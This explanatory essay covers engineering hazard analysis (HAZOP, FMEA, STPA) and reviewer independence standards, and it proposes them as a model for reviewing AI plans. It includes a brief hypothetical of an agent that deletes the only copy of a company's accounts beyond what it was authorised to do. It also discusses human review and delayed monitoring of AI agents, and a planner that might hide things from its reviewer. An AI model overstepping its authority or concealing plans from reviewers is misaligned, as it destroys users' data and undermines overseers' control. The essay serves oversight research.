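# Independent hazard analysis of engineering designs as a model for reviewing AI plans

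## What hazard analysis is and why it is proposed for AI plans

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a design or plan could cause harm. Engineers do it before anyone builds the design or acts on the plan. In fields such as chemical processing, aviation and nuclear power, it usually involves people who did not draw up the design. The proposal for AI copies this arrangement, with one system proposing a plan and a different system, or a person, working out what would happen if the plan went ahead.

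An accident at a chemical plant illustrates what the search for hazards is meant to find and how it can go wrong. Trevor Kletz described the accident in *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (1981), an issue of the safety newsletter he wrote for the British chemical company ICI. At another company, a computer controlled a batch reactor, a vessel that makes one load of product at a time. As an apparent precaution, the computer's programmers had set it to leave every control where it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere on the plant.

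One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It froze the controls and sounded the alarm. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water to the condenser, so the flow stayed low. The operators checked the gearbox and found that the oil level was normal and the signal was false. By then the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had opened and the contents had escaped into the atmosphere.

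Several people could have noticed the problem beforehand. The programmers knew what the computer would do on a fault, and the process engineers presumably knew that the reaction needed more cooling once the catalyst was in. A team had even reviewed the plant with a HAZOP-type study (a hazard and operability study, in which a team applies set guide words to each part of a design to find harmful deviations). But Kletz wrote that the team did not understand the computer's inner workings and regarded it as a "black box" that would do what they wanted. They should have asked exactly what the computer would do if there was less flow, more temperature, a loss of power or a lost signal, and what would follow. Engineers later adapted HAZOP to computers under the name Chazop, and *Computer Control and Human Error*, a later book by Kletz and co-authors, surveys the versions.

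This is an awkward case for anyone who thinks that a separate review is enough, because the plant had one.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. In the reactor it was a state in which the reaction gave off heat while too little cooling water flowed. Published definitions vary in breadth. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC, 2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to HAZOP, defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", where harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to assets or to the environment. A drum of solvent standing in a corner would qualify. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, uses a narrower definition, in which a system is in a hazardous state when there are conditions under which a loss can occur. In the reactor, those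 conditions depended on timing. If the computer had frozen the same controls late in the batch, when the reaction was nearly over, probably nothing would have happened.

A consequence is an outcome of an event. IEC counts good outcomes as well as bad ones, and notes that early consequences can escalate through knock-on effects, as they did when low cooling led to high temperature and then to a release.

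A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard or limits its consequences. The definition in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* includes actions by people as well as devices. The relief valve limited the consequences by relieving the pressure, though it also let the contents out. The programmers presumably thought of the alarm as a safeguard too, but it drew the operators' attention to a gearbox that had no fault.

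Design intent is what the designer wants a part of a design, or a step of a plan, to do. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from it. The reactor is a difficult case because its computer never deviated from its own design intent. It held the controls and sounded the alarm as its programmers had wanted, so a reviewer who checked only whether the computer worked to specification would have found no problem.

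Leveson thinks software normally causes losses this way, by doing what its developers intended when that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. Her earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World*, discusses a British batch-reactor accident, evidently the same one, alongside the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, the deployment of its landing legs produced spurious signals, which engineers had expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the onboard software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines too early. On Leveson's account, no component failed in either accident. The reactor's false oil signal was arguably a component failure, but the rule would have held the cooling-water flow fixed even if the oil really had been low.

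The planner is whoever or whatever produces the plan or design, and the reviewer is the person, team or system that examines it before anyone carries it out. In the reactor case, the programmers who wrote the fault rule were planners and the study team were reviewers. Planners and reviewers both need a world model, which is whatever they use to predict what an action will cause. It can be an engineer's experience, a set of equations, a simulator or the knowledge a language model gained in training.

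Leveson has a related but narrower notion, the "process model", which is a controller's picture of the current state of the thing it controls, updated by feedback. In software it may be just a few variables. A world model also has to cover what happens next. The rule in the reactor's computer accounted for whether a fault existed, but not for what the reaction would do in the following minutes with the water held low.

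The meaning of "hazard analysis" has changed. In ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.96*, from February 1977, Kletz used "HAZOP" for finding out which hazards are present and "hazard analysis" for deciding what to do about them. That decision could involve estimating how often a hazard would occur and how bad it would be, then comparing the result with a target. "Hazard analysis" now commonly includes finding the hazards, which is the part the AI proposal mainly borrows. But a reviewer who finds a possible harm in a plan still has to judge whether it is likely and serious enough to stop the plan.

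### From designs to plans, and from plans to agents

Plans fit this scheme fairly easily. IEC allows the "part" under study to be a step in an operational sequence, and mentions stages in a procedure and clauses in a contract as things a team might examine. Its worked examples include emergency planning and a horn procedure in a train stabling yard. So engineers already apply guide words to sequences of actions as well as to pipes and valves.

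Another incident, which Kletz reported in the 1977 newsletter, resembles a one-step plan. A storage tank had a vent just big enough for a pump that drew out liquid at 30 cubic metres an hour. Someone connected the tank to another pump with a capacity of 65 cubic metres an hour, and ICI recorded that nobody checked whether the vent was still adequate. The bigger pump worked as intended, but it removed liquid faster than air could enter to replace it, so the pressure inside dropped and the tank collapsed inward.

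Nobody involved wanted to destroy a tank. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes requirements from constraints, which helps describe what went wrong. Requirements come from the mission, which for a chemical plant is to make chemicals. Constraints limit how the plant may do that. For example, it must not expose bystanders to toxins. A planner that works only from the stated goal can achieve it completely and still break a constraint that nobody wrote down. Writing down every constraint is hard, partly because constraints can conflict. Leveson gives the example of an automated train door, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must also open anywhere in an emergency.

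AI systems can run into the same problem in two settings. In the simpler one, the AI outputs a plan and stops, and somebody else decides whether to use it. The plan might be a maintenance schedule, a laboratory protocol or a change to a computer program. Reviewers can examine it before anyone acts on it, much as they can examine an engineering drawing before construction begins.

An agent, by contrast, carries out its plans. It is typically a language model with access to tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The agent chooses an action, performs it, reads the result and chooses the next one, so the complete plan may never exist in one place. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes a folder of old files that contains the only copy of last year's accounts. This frees the space the user asked for but destroys the accounts. If the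 user had not authorised any deletion, it was also an overeager action, meaning one that goes beyond what the user allowed in order to finish the task. But an action can be harmful even if it was authorised, as connecting the bigger pump may well have been.

Reviewing an agent's actions beforehand requires making the agent pause before it acts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic AI company, based on public documents and a few assumptions. People at this company ordinarily review an agent's code before it enters the codebase, and they usually have to approve any command that is not on a permitted list. At both points, a reviewer could ask about consequences while the answer can still affect what happens. The company also monitors agents with a 30-minute delay, and the paper questions whether that is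 adequate given how fast agents act. Monitoring after an action may limit the damage, but it cannot replace a review made in advance.

### Who has to predict the consequences

Whether the engineering arrangement can work for AI depends on two questions. The first is whether someone other than the planner can examine a plan's consequences. If so, the second is whether this removes the need to predict the world or only moves that need from the planner to the reviewer.

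Engineering practice partly supports giving specialist reviewers the job of finding side effects. The IEC guide describes a HAZOP as the work of a team of specialists from various disciplines under a trained leader, and such teams are routine in the process industries. But the guide also says that designers should ensure that a system will not fail under any foreseeable set of conditions, and should look for undesirable behaviour so that they can design it out or reduce its effects. A HAZOP, it says, should enhance sound design and not substitute for it. If an AI planner knew nothing about side effects and left them all to reviewers, those reviewers would therefore have to do more than their counterparts in engineering.

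It also matters what "someone other than the planner" means. A reviewer can be separate from the planner in knowledge, incentives or authority, and may be separate in one but not the others. For example, a second copy of the same language model could have the power to block a plan but have the same knowledge as the first.

The storage tank is a good test of the second part. A HAZOP team would apply the guide word "more" to the flow out of the tank and ask what could happen. Answering that takes somebody who knows that the vent copes with 30 cubic metres an hour, that the new pump can draw 65, and that a storage tank of this kind cannot stand much of a vacuum. According to ICI, the operators were amazed that a three-inch vent was too small. If they had been the reviewers, they might have asked about a higher flow and still wrongly concluded that the vent was big enough.

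The planner also has to make some predictions. Whoever chose the bigger pump correctly predicted that it would move more liquid. A planner could conceivably leave a reviewer to predict the action's other effects. This might still be worthwhile if checking a proposed action for harm takes less knowledge than coming up with a good one, or if people find it easier to trust a reviewer than a planner. But shifting the work of prediction would bring a different and smaller benefit than eliminating it.

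### Analysing an AI system and analysing its plan

Some recent work on hazard analysis for AI examines how a larger system, with the AI as one component, could become unsafe, rather than reviewing the AI's plans. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) take this approach, as do Carlucci and colleagues for their generic company. All three use STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which identifies control actions that are unsafe even when no component fails.

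Hazard analysis of a plan takes a particular proposal, such as this change to this database tonight, and asks what it would cause. Starting from a specific proposal affects which methods are suitable. Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP for their purpose because it assumes well-defined process nodes with a clear design intent, rather than adversarial dynamics. They also decided against FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each component can fail and traces what follows) because it is less suited to risks that arise from interactions. A company full of people and AI agents is hard to divide into nodes, but a written plan often comes already divided into steps, each with a purpose, so the first objection to HAZOP is weaker for plans. The objection about adversaries still applies if the planner might be hiding something.

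The two activities overlap because a reviewer of AI plans is itself a component of the system that contains it, and can malfunction like any other component. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers with hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that influences the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

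There are three main positions on whether separate review can make AI plans safe. The first is that an AI can propose plans and leave separate reviewers, human or machine, to judge the consequences. The second is that the planner itself must foresee the harm its plans would do, however they are reviewed afterwards. The third is that review works only as long as the reviewers can follow what the planner is doing.

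## How HAZOP and FMEA find hazards in a design

The three positions disagree about how much of an engineering review would carry over to AI plans. In such a review, HAZOP, FMEA and STPA each give reviewers a way to generate questions about a design, which the reviewers then have to answer from what they know.

### Running a HAZOP

Designers freeze the drawings before a HAZOP study so that the design doesn't change while the team examines it. An early study has more influence on the design, but the team can do little with half-finished drawings. Engineers usually compromise by running the study as a final check once the detailed design is complete, according to Rausand's lecture slides *HAZOP* (2005). By then the team should have piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show the pipes, valves and sensors, along with equipment data sheets, heat and material balances, safety data on the chemicals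 and provisional operating instructions.

The team divides the plant into nodes, such as a vessel, a pump or a length of pipe, each small enough for the team to say what it is supposed to do. They write this down as the node's design intent. Lihou, in *Hazard & Operability Studies*, gives the example of a cooling-water circuit whose intent is to keep water circulating at a stated initial temperature and flow rate. Most of the work happens at this low level because an intent like "make the chemical safely" is too broad for anyone to list the ways of departing from it.

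Next the team picks a parameter, such as flow, temperature or pressure, and combines it with a guide word to get a deviation. The usual guide words are these, with examples for cooling water:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No water flows |
| More | A quantity is too high | The water arrives too warm |
| Less | A quantity is too low | The water flows too slowly |
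| Reverse | The opposite of the intent happens | Water flows back towards the pump |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Chemicals get into the water |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Water reaches one cooling coil out of two |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The line carries a different liquid |

Teams add words such as "early", "late", "before" and "after" for operations that happen in sequence. Some combinations make no sense. Lihou notes that "no temperature", for example, would mean absolute zero. Crawley (2018) reports in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* that study leaders in the 1980s often read out every combination anyway, and team members became so used to this that they objected when a leader sensibly left one out. Crawley, who co-wrote a standard guide to the method, prefers to agree on a matrix of meaningful combinations beforehand. A good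 leader turns "no flow" into specific questions, such as what would happen if this pump tripped or that valve closed, and then asks what else could stop the flow.

A deviation is different from its cause. "No flow" is a deviation, and a failed pump is one possible cause. Rausand also lists a blockage, a burst pipe, a wrongly fitted return valve and a section isolated by mistake. A team that began with the pump might deal with it and not look for the other causes.

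For each credible cause, the team works out the consequence. Lihou's rule is to ignore any protection already in the design while doing this. Suppose a valve can close by itself, and the control room has an alarm for this. If the team ignores the alarm, they may find that the closed valve would overpressure equipment upstream and create a fire risk within three minutes, so the alarm gives little protection. They could miss this if they assumed the operator would respond and recorded the consequences as minimal.

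The team then lists the existing safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. If not, it recommends an action and names someone to carry it out. After that it moves to the next combination, and eventually to the next node.

### Cooling water to a reactor

Suppose a reactor receives a steady feed of chemicals that give off heat as they react. Water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The node is the supply line from the pump to the jacket, including a strainer that catches debris and a valve that controls the flow. Its design intent is to deliver 10,000 litres of water an hour at 20°C for as long as the reaction runs. Part of the worksheet might look like this:

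| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump stops | The reactor overheats, the reaction runs away and the vessel may release its contents | High-temperature alarm on the reactor; relief valve | Stop the chemical feed automatically if the water stops |
| Less flow | Debris partly blocks the strainer | The reactor warms slowly and may run away later | High-temperature alarm on the reactor; relief valve | Fit a gauge that shows the pressure drop across the strainer |
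| More temperature | The fan in the cooling tower fails | Water flows at the normal rate but removes too little heat | High-temperature alarm on the reactor; relief valve | Fit a temperature alarm on the water supply |
| As well as flow | Corrosion makes a hole in the jacket wall | Water leaks into the reactor, or chemicals leak into the water | Periodic inspection | Test the returning water for contamination |

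The "no flow" entry leaves out most of the analysis. Many reactions speed up as they get hotter and so give off heat even faster, which is what "runs away" means. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, by Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, describes the same cascade from lost cooling water through a runaway reaction and overpressure to a release. To judge the safeguards, somebody has to work out the times and quantities involved, which the guide words don't provide. If the reaction becomes unstoppable four minutes after the water stops, and the reactor takes three minutes to get hot enough to sound the alarm, the operator has one minute to work out what is wrong and fix it. The relief valve helps only if it can let the contents out as fast as the reaction makes gas.

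Lihou warns against automatically adding alarms and trips as corrective actions, because these can fail, shut the plant down for no reason or confuse operators who don't understand them. If a strainer keeps blocking, it may be better to ask whether the pump needs one. Taking it out would remove the cause, provided the debris does no damage downstream.

A HAZOP team would list the frozen controls in Kletz's batch reactor as a cause of "less flow", along with the blocked strainer. But a piping diagram might show only that a computer operated the valve, so the team would need someone who knew that the computer was programmed to freeze the controls after a fault.

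This makes it hard to say how thorough a HAZOP is. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *HAZOP*, says the guide words ensure complete coverage of all possible problems, but Mocellin and colleagues say the formal structure gives people a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive. The guide words can cover every direction in which a listed parameter might depart from its intent, which is an advantage over unstructured discussion, but they can't cover every cause and consequence, because those lists are open-ended.

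Analyzing an operation that proceeds in steps requires extra information. For each step, ASEMS calls for the state of the equipment (such as whether a fill line is open or a stirrer is running), any automatic interlocks, and the condition for moving on to the next step. Crawley complains that teams in the 1980s tended to treat such operations like continuous ones and so missed possible outcomes. The 2015 edition of the guide Crawley co-wrote includes a HAZOP of a written procedure, with the conclusion that the procedure itself was dangerous.

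### Who began HAZOP, and how it spread

HAZOP was developed at ICI in the 1960s, when the company's new plants were growing quickly and some were starting up badly. Crawley recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of startup. ICI already reviewed its designs, but according to ASEMS, it concluded that the quality of these reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team.

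People often credit Kletz with inventing HAZOP, but he denied it. In his account, reported in Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee applied "critical examination", a technique ICI used for questioning management decisions, to the design of a new phenol plant. C&I's *Safety first* (2016), a magazine history of ICI's safety work, describes a team of three that met three days a week for four months. The team first asked about alternatives to each part of the design, and later switched to asking how it could deviate. Kletz called this the first recognisable HAZOP, though he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest at the time. Rausand dates ICI's first work on the method to 1963, while Crawley puts the phenol study in 1964.

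Crawley agrees that HAZOP grew out of the phenol study, but calls two other ICI men, Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell, the "real instigators". They led a trial of the fully developed method on a boiler plant in 1968. A Chemical Processing podcast, *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety*, attributes the original study to another ICI engineer, Lawley, whom Crawley lists among those who developed the method afterwards. Kletz and Crawley could both be right, since Kletz was describing the first study and Crawley the first test of the finished procedure. In either version, it took several years of practice to turn an intensive study of one plant into a method other teams could repeat.

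HAZOP was routine for new plants inside ICI by 1974, but it came into wider use only after an explosion at the Nypro chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people on 1 June that year. As Turney recounts in *Flixborough* (2014), the site's managers had removed a cracked reactor from a row of six about two months earlier and bridged the gap with a pipe. Workers made the pipe on site, without engineering drawings or calculations, and propped it up on scaffolding. The pipe gave way during a restart, and tons of boiling cyclohexane escaped and ignited.

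The Institution of Chemical Engineers ran the first HAZOP course outside ICI shortly afterwards, with ICI tutors, and the course was full. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977. Oil companies adopted the method next, followed by the food and water industries, where contamination is a greater concern than explosions.

The first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, published in the months after the explosion, recommended a thorough hazard and operability study even for minor modifications. Turney believes that such a system, together with sound design rules, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. That seems right if the study had included a mechanical engineer. But the plant's works engineer had left, and the official inquiry found that none of the remaining senior staff could recognise a simple engineering problem. If those same people had carried out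 a HAZOP, they might have considered "more pressure" and still approved the pipe.

### FMEA and the risk priority number

FMEA starts from the equipment. Analysts list the components of a design and what each one is for. They then write down the ways each component could fail, called its failure modes, and trace the effects outwards to the whole system. The US military issued a procedure for FMEA in 1949, before HAZOP existed, and the car industry now uses it heavily.

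The valve that controls the reactor's cooling water, for example, could stick shut, stick open, leak when closed or respond too slowly. If it sticks shut, no water passes, the jacket stops removing heat and the reactor overheats. A HAZOP team could find the same accident by starting with "no flow" and looking for causes.

HAZOP and FMEA overlap, but each is better at some things. FMEA would probably have contributed little in the case of ICI's collapsed storage tank, because the bigger pump never failed. The HAZOP deviation "more flow" leads to the problem much more directly. But a HAZOP can miss the details of a piece of equipment. Crawley describes a drain valve whose spring pushed it shut harder than the process pressure could push it open, so the oil could not drain. Nobody could have spotted this from the drawing, because the valve's symbol did not show its type. Crawley suggests that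 HAZOP teams should recommend an FMEA for critical equipment, with particular attention to the extremes of its operating range.

An FMEA can produce far more failure modes than anyone has time to fix, so teams rank them. The traditional ranking uses the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Analysts using FMEA score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, with higher scores being worse. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss the problem.

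Suppose one failure scores 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and another scores 4, 6 and 5. Both have an RPN of 120 (8 × 3 × 5 and 4 × 6 × 5), so they rank equally. But on the car industry's scale, a severity of 8 means that the car loses a function it needs for normal driving, while a 4 is more like a very objectionable noise or vibration. A failure that endangers life could even tie with a slight annoyance, since 10 × 3 × 4 and 2 × 10 × 6 also equal 120.

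The scores are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. An 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. In the American car industry's 2008 FMEA manual, an occurrence score of 6 corresponds to about one failure in 500 and a 3 to about one in 100,000, yet this 200-fold difference only doubles the RPN. So it isn't obvious which of the first two failures deserves attention first, and a team that looked only at the RPN would not see that the question needed discussion.

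In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Teams look up the priority in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For example, scores of 9, 2 and 7 give a high priority and scores of 6, 3 and 7 give a low one, although both sets have an RPN of 126. The table still leaves some ties, including the one between 8-3-5 and 4-6-5, which are both medium.

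### STPA and unsafe control actions

Analysts use HAZOP to look for departures from the design intent and FMEA to look for component failures. Leveson devised STPA for accidents caused by software or by interactions between components. These accidents can happen even when no component fails and nothing departs from the design intent.

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of each controller (a person, a computer or an organisation), the commands it can give and the feedback it receives. For every command, they look for four types of unsafe control action. With the computer in Kletz's batch reactor as the controller, examples would be:

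- The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The computer never increases the cooling water after the catalyst goes in.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. The computer adds catalyst when no cooling water is available.
- The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The computer adds catalyst first and starts the cooling afterwards.
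- The controller stops a command too soon or continues it for too long. The computer begins to increase the cooling water and stops partway.

In the real accident, the computer stopped partway. Analysts who had identified this possibility would ask why the computer might stop, given the signals it receives and the rules it follows. One answer is the fault rule. They could then write a constraint for the software, for example that once the catalyst is in, the computer must raise the cooling water to the required flow whatever other faults it detects.

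A HAZOP could have reached the same scenario through the deviation "less flow". STPA has the advantage of showing the computer in its diagram as a controller, with commands for the team to examine, which makes it harder to leave the computer as a black box. Even so, analysts who did not know about the fault rule could correctly write "stops too soon" and still not think of a reason why it would.

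### What the methods need to work on

All three methods require an explicit description of the design. HAZOP needs drawings and a stated intent for each node, FMEA needs a list of components and their functions, and STPA needs the control structure. According to ASEMS, the detailed design and operating information a HAZOP requires is often unavailable. The description also has to stay accurate, because if somebody changes the design after the study, the team's conclusions may no longer apply to what gets built. At Flixborough, there were no drawings of the new pipe for a reviewer to start with.

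A HAZOP also needs people who can say what each deviation would cause. Crawley describes an investigation into the collapse of a water tank on an offshore platform. After testing and rejecting one explanation after another, the investigators ran a HAZOP on the tank and the pipes connected to it. None of the guide words helped until one prompted a team member to say, slowly, that liquid might collect at the end of the vent line, which could create a vacuum and make the tank collapse. The drawings had shown the small water seal at the foot of the vent all along. Crawley thinks an ordinary HAZOP before the accident would probably not have found this hazard.

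## Who reviews an engineering design and how independent they are

In engineering, the group that works out a design's consequences is only partly separate from its designers, although the proposal for AI assumes a fully separate group. A HAZOP team normally includes people who drew up the design, and only the leader has to come from outside. For more dangerous systems, engineers add assessors who are further removed from the project, but these assessors mostly check someone else's analysis.

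A reviewer can be separate from the designer in knowledge, incentives or authority. A reviewer with separate knowledge forms their own picture of the design and what it would do, without relying on the designer's. One with separate incentives gains nothing from the design going ahead on time and within budget. One with separate authority can stop the work even if the designer wants to continue, or reports to somebody who can. A reviewer can have one kind of separation without another. A consultant from another company may have no stake in a project but learn everything about it from the designer's own calculations. A colleague at the next desk might redo the calculations from scratch but have the same boss and deadline as the designer.

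### Who sits on a HAZOP team

In the US, the workplace safety regulator OSHA requires a hazard analysis for processes that involve large enough amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. Under its rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), the team doing the analysis must have expertise in engineering and process operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience and knowledge of the particular process, and one must know the method of analysis. No member has to be independent, so an engineer who designed the plant could sit on the team or lead it. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, has the same membership requirements.

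The American rule doesn't give the team the power to stop anything, either. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations and document how it did so. At a new plant it must do this before startup, so an open recommendation can cause a delay, but the employer decides how to close it. Employees and their representatives have a right to see the analysis, so it is at least open to people who could get hurt if it is wrong.

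The international guide to HAZOP is stricter about the leader. In its 2001 edition, IEC recommends a leader who is "not closely associated with the design team and the project". *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a white paper from the process safety consultancy Primatech, lists no change to this in the 2016 edition. But IEC also wants the viewpoints of the designer and the user in every study. The designer explains the design and is one of the main people expected to answer when the leader asks how a deviation, such as a loss of flow, could occur and how the system would respond.

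In Australia, the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a similar meeting, in which the process designer explains each pipeline's purpose, operating conditions and protective systems before the team applies any guide words to it. Everyone apart from the chair should be highly familiar with the drawings. Rausand likewise wants a leader with no responsibility for the process, but puts the project engineer and the process engineer on the basic team. For a batch process, though, ASEMS considers it vital that even the leader understand the process in some detail before the study begins.

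An independent leader probably helps more by improving how the team asks its questions than by identifying hazards. The 2016 edition of the guide changed the leader's task from conducting the study to facilitating it, and Primatech comments that leaders don't necessarily identify hazards themselves. But if a designer dismisses "reverse flow" as impossible, a leader who has no design to defend can insist on hearing why.

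This independence has limits. Under the guide, the project manager appoints the study leader and provides the resources for the study. The City of Winnipeg's *WSTP CHAIR and HAZOP Procedures* has the consultant's design manager arrange for an "independent" facilitator. A facilitator who hopes for more work from the same consultant has some reason not to challenge the design too hard. New South Wales reduces this problem when a HAZOP is a condition of planning consent, because the head of the planning department typically has to approve the chair. At the Australian power company Hydro Tasmania (2026), high-risk projects need a trained HAZOP facilitator, but the project team can lead the study itself if the risk is lower.

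The designers also have a large say in what happens after the study. IEC has the team record its recommendations for the people responsible for the design to consider. According to Primatech, the team leader and a management representative must sign the final report, and the representative should preferably be the manager who asked for the study.

### Stricter independence for more dangerous systems

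Other standards require more separation as the possible harm increases. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as automatically stopping the chemical feed to a reactor that has lost its cooling water. It grades these functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. If a function operates only on rare demands, SIL 1 allows it to fail at most one time in ten and SIL 4 at most one time in ten thousand. Somebody must then carry out a functional safety assessment, which judges from the evidence whether the system is safe enough. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces part of the standard's scheme for choosing this assessor, which works as follows:

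| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A different person |
| SIL 2 | A different person, or a different department in harder cases |
| SIL 3 | A different department, or a different organisation in harder cases |
| SIL 4 | A different organisation |

A case is harder if the design is new or complex, or if the company has little experience with anything similar. For earlier stages of a project, including the hazard analysis, the standard uses a similar scale based on how many people an accident could injure or kill.

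The automation firm Omron (2025) explains that an in-house group can count as a "different organisation" if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers. A small company, however, may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. Intertek (2026) warns that adding independence late in a project can cause delays. It sells these assessments, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but it's plausible that an assessor who arrives at the end will find problems that are expensive to fix.

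The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has similar "confirmation measures", with three grades of mandatory independence. At the lowest grade, the reviewer must be a different person from the one who produced the work. At the next, the reviewer must be from outside the team and have a different direct superior. At the highest, the reviewer must be independent of the whole department in management, resources and authority to release the product. For most of these measures, the required grade depends on how dangerous a malfunction would be.

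The review of the hazard analysis is an exception, and always needs the highest grade. This makes sense because the hazard analysis rates how dangerous everything else is. If that rating also determined who checked the analysis, engineers who underrated a hazard would make their own mistake less likely to be found. An AI planner that decided which of its own plans were risky enough to review would create the same problem.

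DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires independence only for some objectives. Developers of level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence". For level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, the numbers are 26 and 2. In verification, independence means that a person other than the item's developer, or a software tool, checks the item. At levels A and B, for example, the programmer can't be the only one to check that the source code complies with the requirements it implements. In quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure that problems get fixed.

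Someone who independently checks a piece of code can still work for the same company as the programmer and use the same requirements. If a requirement is dangerous, code that implements it perfectly will pass this check. Aircraft makers have to deal with dangerous requirements mainly through a separate safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems.

### NASA and nuclear power

NASA goes furthest in separating what the reviewers know from what the designers know. It set up its independent verification and validation programme in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993, as part of its response to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its analysts examine the software of NASA's most important missions during development. They check whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it shouldn't, and whether it will respond properly under adverse conditions. The last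 two questions resemble those in a hazard analysis.

NASA's programme aims for technical, managerial and financial independence, which are terms from the engineering standard IEEE 1012. Managerial independence means that the analysts choose what to examine and how, and can report what they find without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the analysts' budget, so a project can't save money by cutting its own review. These two mainly separate the analysts' incentives from the developers'. Technical independence requires the analysts to form their own understanding of the problem and of how the software solves it, partly because people who are close to a solution overlook subtle errors in it.

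The analysts still read the project's requirements, design documents and code, and discuss problems with the developers, but they must not simply adopt the developers' view of whether the system works. The project must respond to the issues they raise, and they can take a disagreement up through NASA's safety organisation, but they can't veto a launch.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires safety assessments of nuclear plants to be checked twice. The operator must arrange an independent verification by people who did not carry out the assessment before using it or submitting it to the regulator. The regulator then does a separate verification. The operator chooses who does the first check but not who does the regulator's, and a national regulator can refuse to license the plant.

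These institutions provide the three kinds of separation to different degrees:

| Institution | Knowledge | Incentives | Authority to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's process safety rule | No, the team must know the process | No | Not for the team, but a new plant can't start with unresolved recommendations |
| HAZOP under the IEC guide | No, the designer takes part | Partly, for the leader | No, the project's managers and designers decide |
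| IEC 61508 assessment | Partly, the assessor judges the developers' evidence | Yes, increasingly at higher levels | The assessor can recommend rejection |
| ISO 26262 confirmation measures | Partly, the reviewer judges the developers' work | Yes, at the higher grades | The assessor can recommend rejection |
| DO-178C | Partly, another person or a tool checks the work | Little | Quality assurance can insist on corrections, and a regulator certifies the aircraft |
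| NASA's programme | Mostly | Yes | No veto, but the analysts can appeal to senior safety officials |
| IAEA requirement | Partly | Yes, for the regulator | Yes, for the regulator |

Engineers mostly keep reviewers' incentives and authority separate from designers', and they do this more thoroughly as the stakes rise. The authority usually belongs to a regulator or a senior manager rather than the team that looked for the hazards. Except in NASA's programme, however, the rules do little to keep the designer's understanding from the reviewers, and the HAZOP guides deliberately include it in the review.

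Kletz's batch reactor suggests why it helps to include designers in a review. Its review team didn't understand the computer, and a programmer in the meeting could have explained the fault rule. But a team that relies on the designer for its facts may also accept the designer's mistakes. This is a concern with the Boeing 737 MAX and the RAF's Nimrod.

For AI plans, the closest equivalent to a HAZOP would therefore be a review by someone or something that can question the planner at length but has no stake in the plan's approval. Using a different model as the reviewer would not be enough, because it might still get its facts from the planner, or its developers might have trained it to approve whatever gets tasks finished.

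### What designers do before the review

Designers have to think about hazards well before a HAZOP team meets, because by then it may be too late to move the plant away from houses. The IEC says the major hazards should be identified at the concept stage, when simpler methods such as checklists are suitable, so that the designers can take them into account. In New South Wales, a developer submits a preliminary hazard analysis with its planning application to show that the risks are not high enough to rule out approval.

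The American rule requires a surprising amount of prediction before any hazard analysis begins. The employer must first compile written information that includes the safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions. According to eCFR, it must also include "an evaluation of the consequences of deviations", which is much of what a HAZOP team writes on its worksheet. For the cooling-water line, somebody would have to come to the meeting already knowing the lowest safe flow and what would happen below it. If a plant's original technical information no longer exists, the employer can develop the information alongside the analysis.

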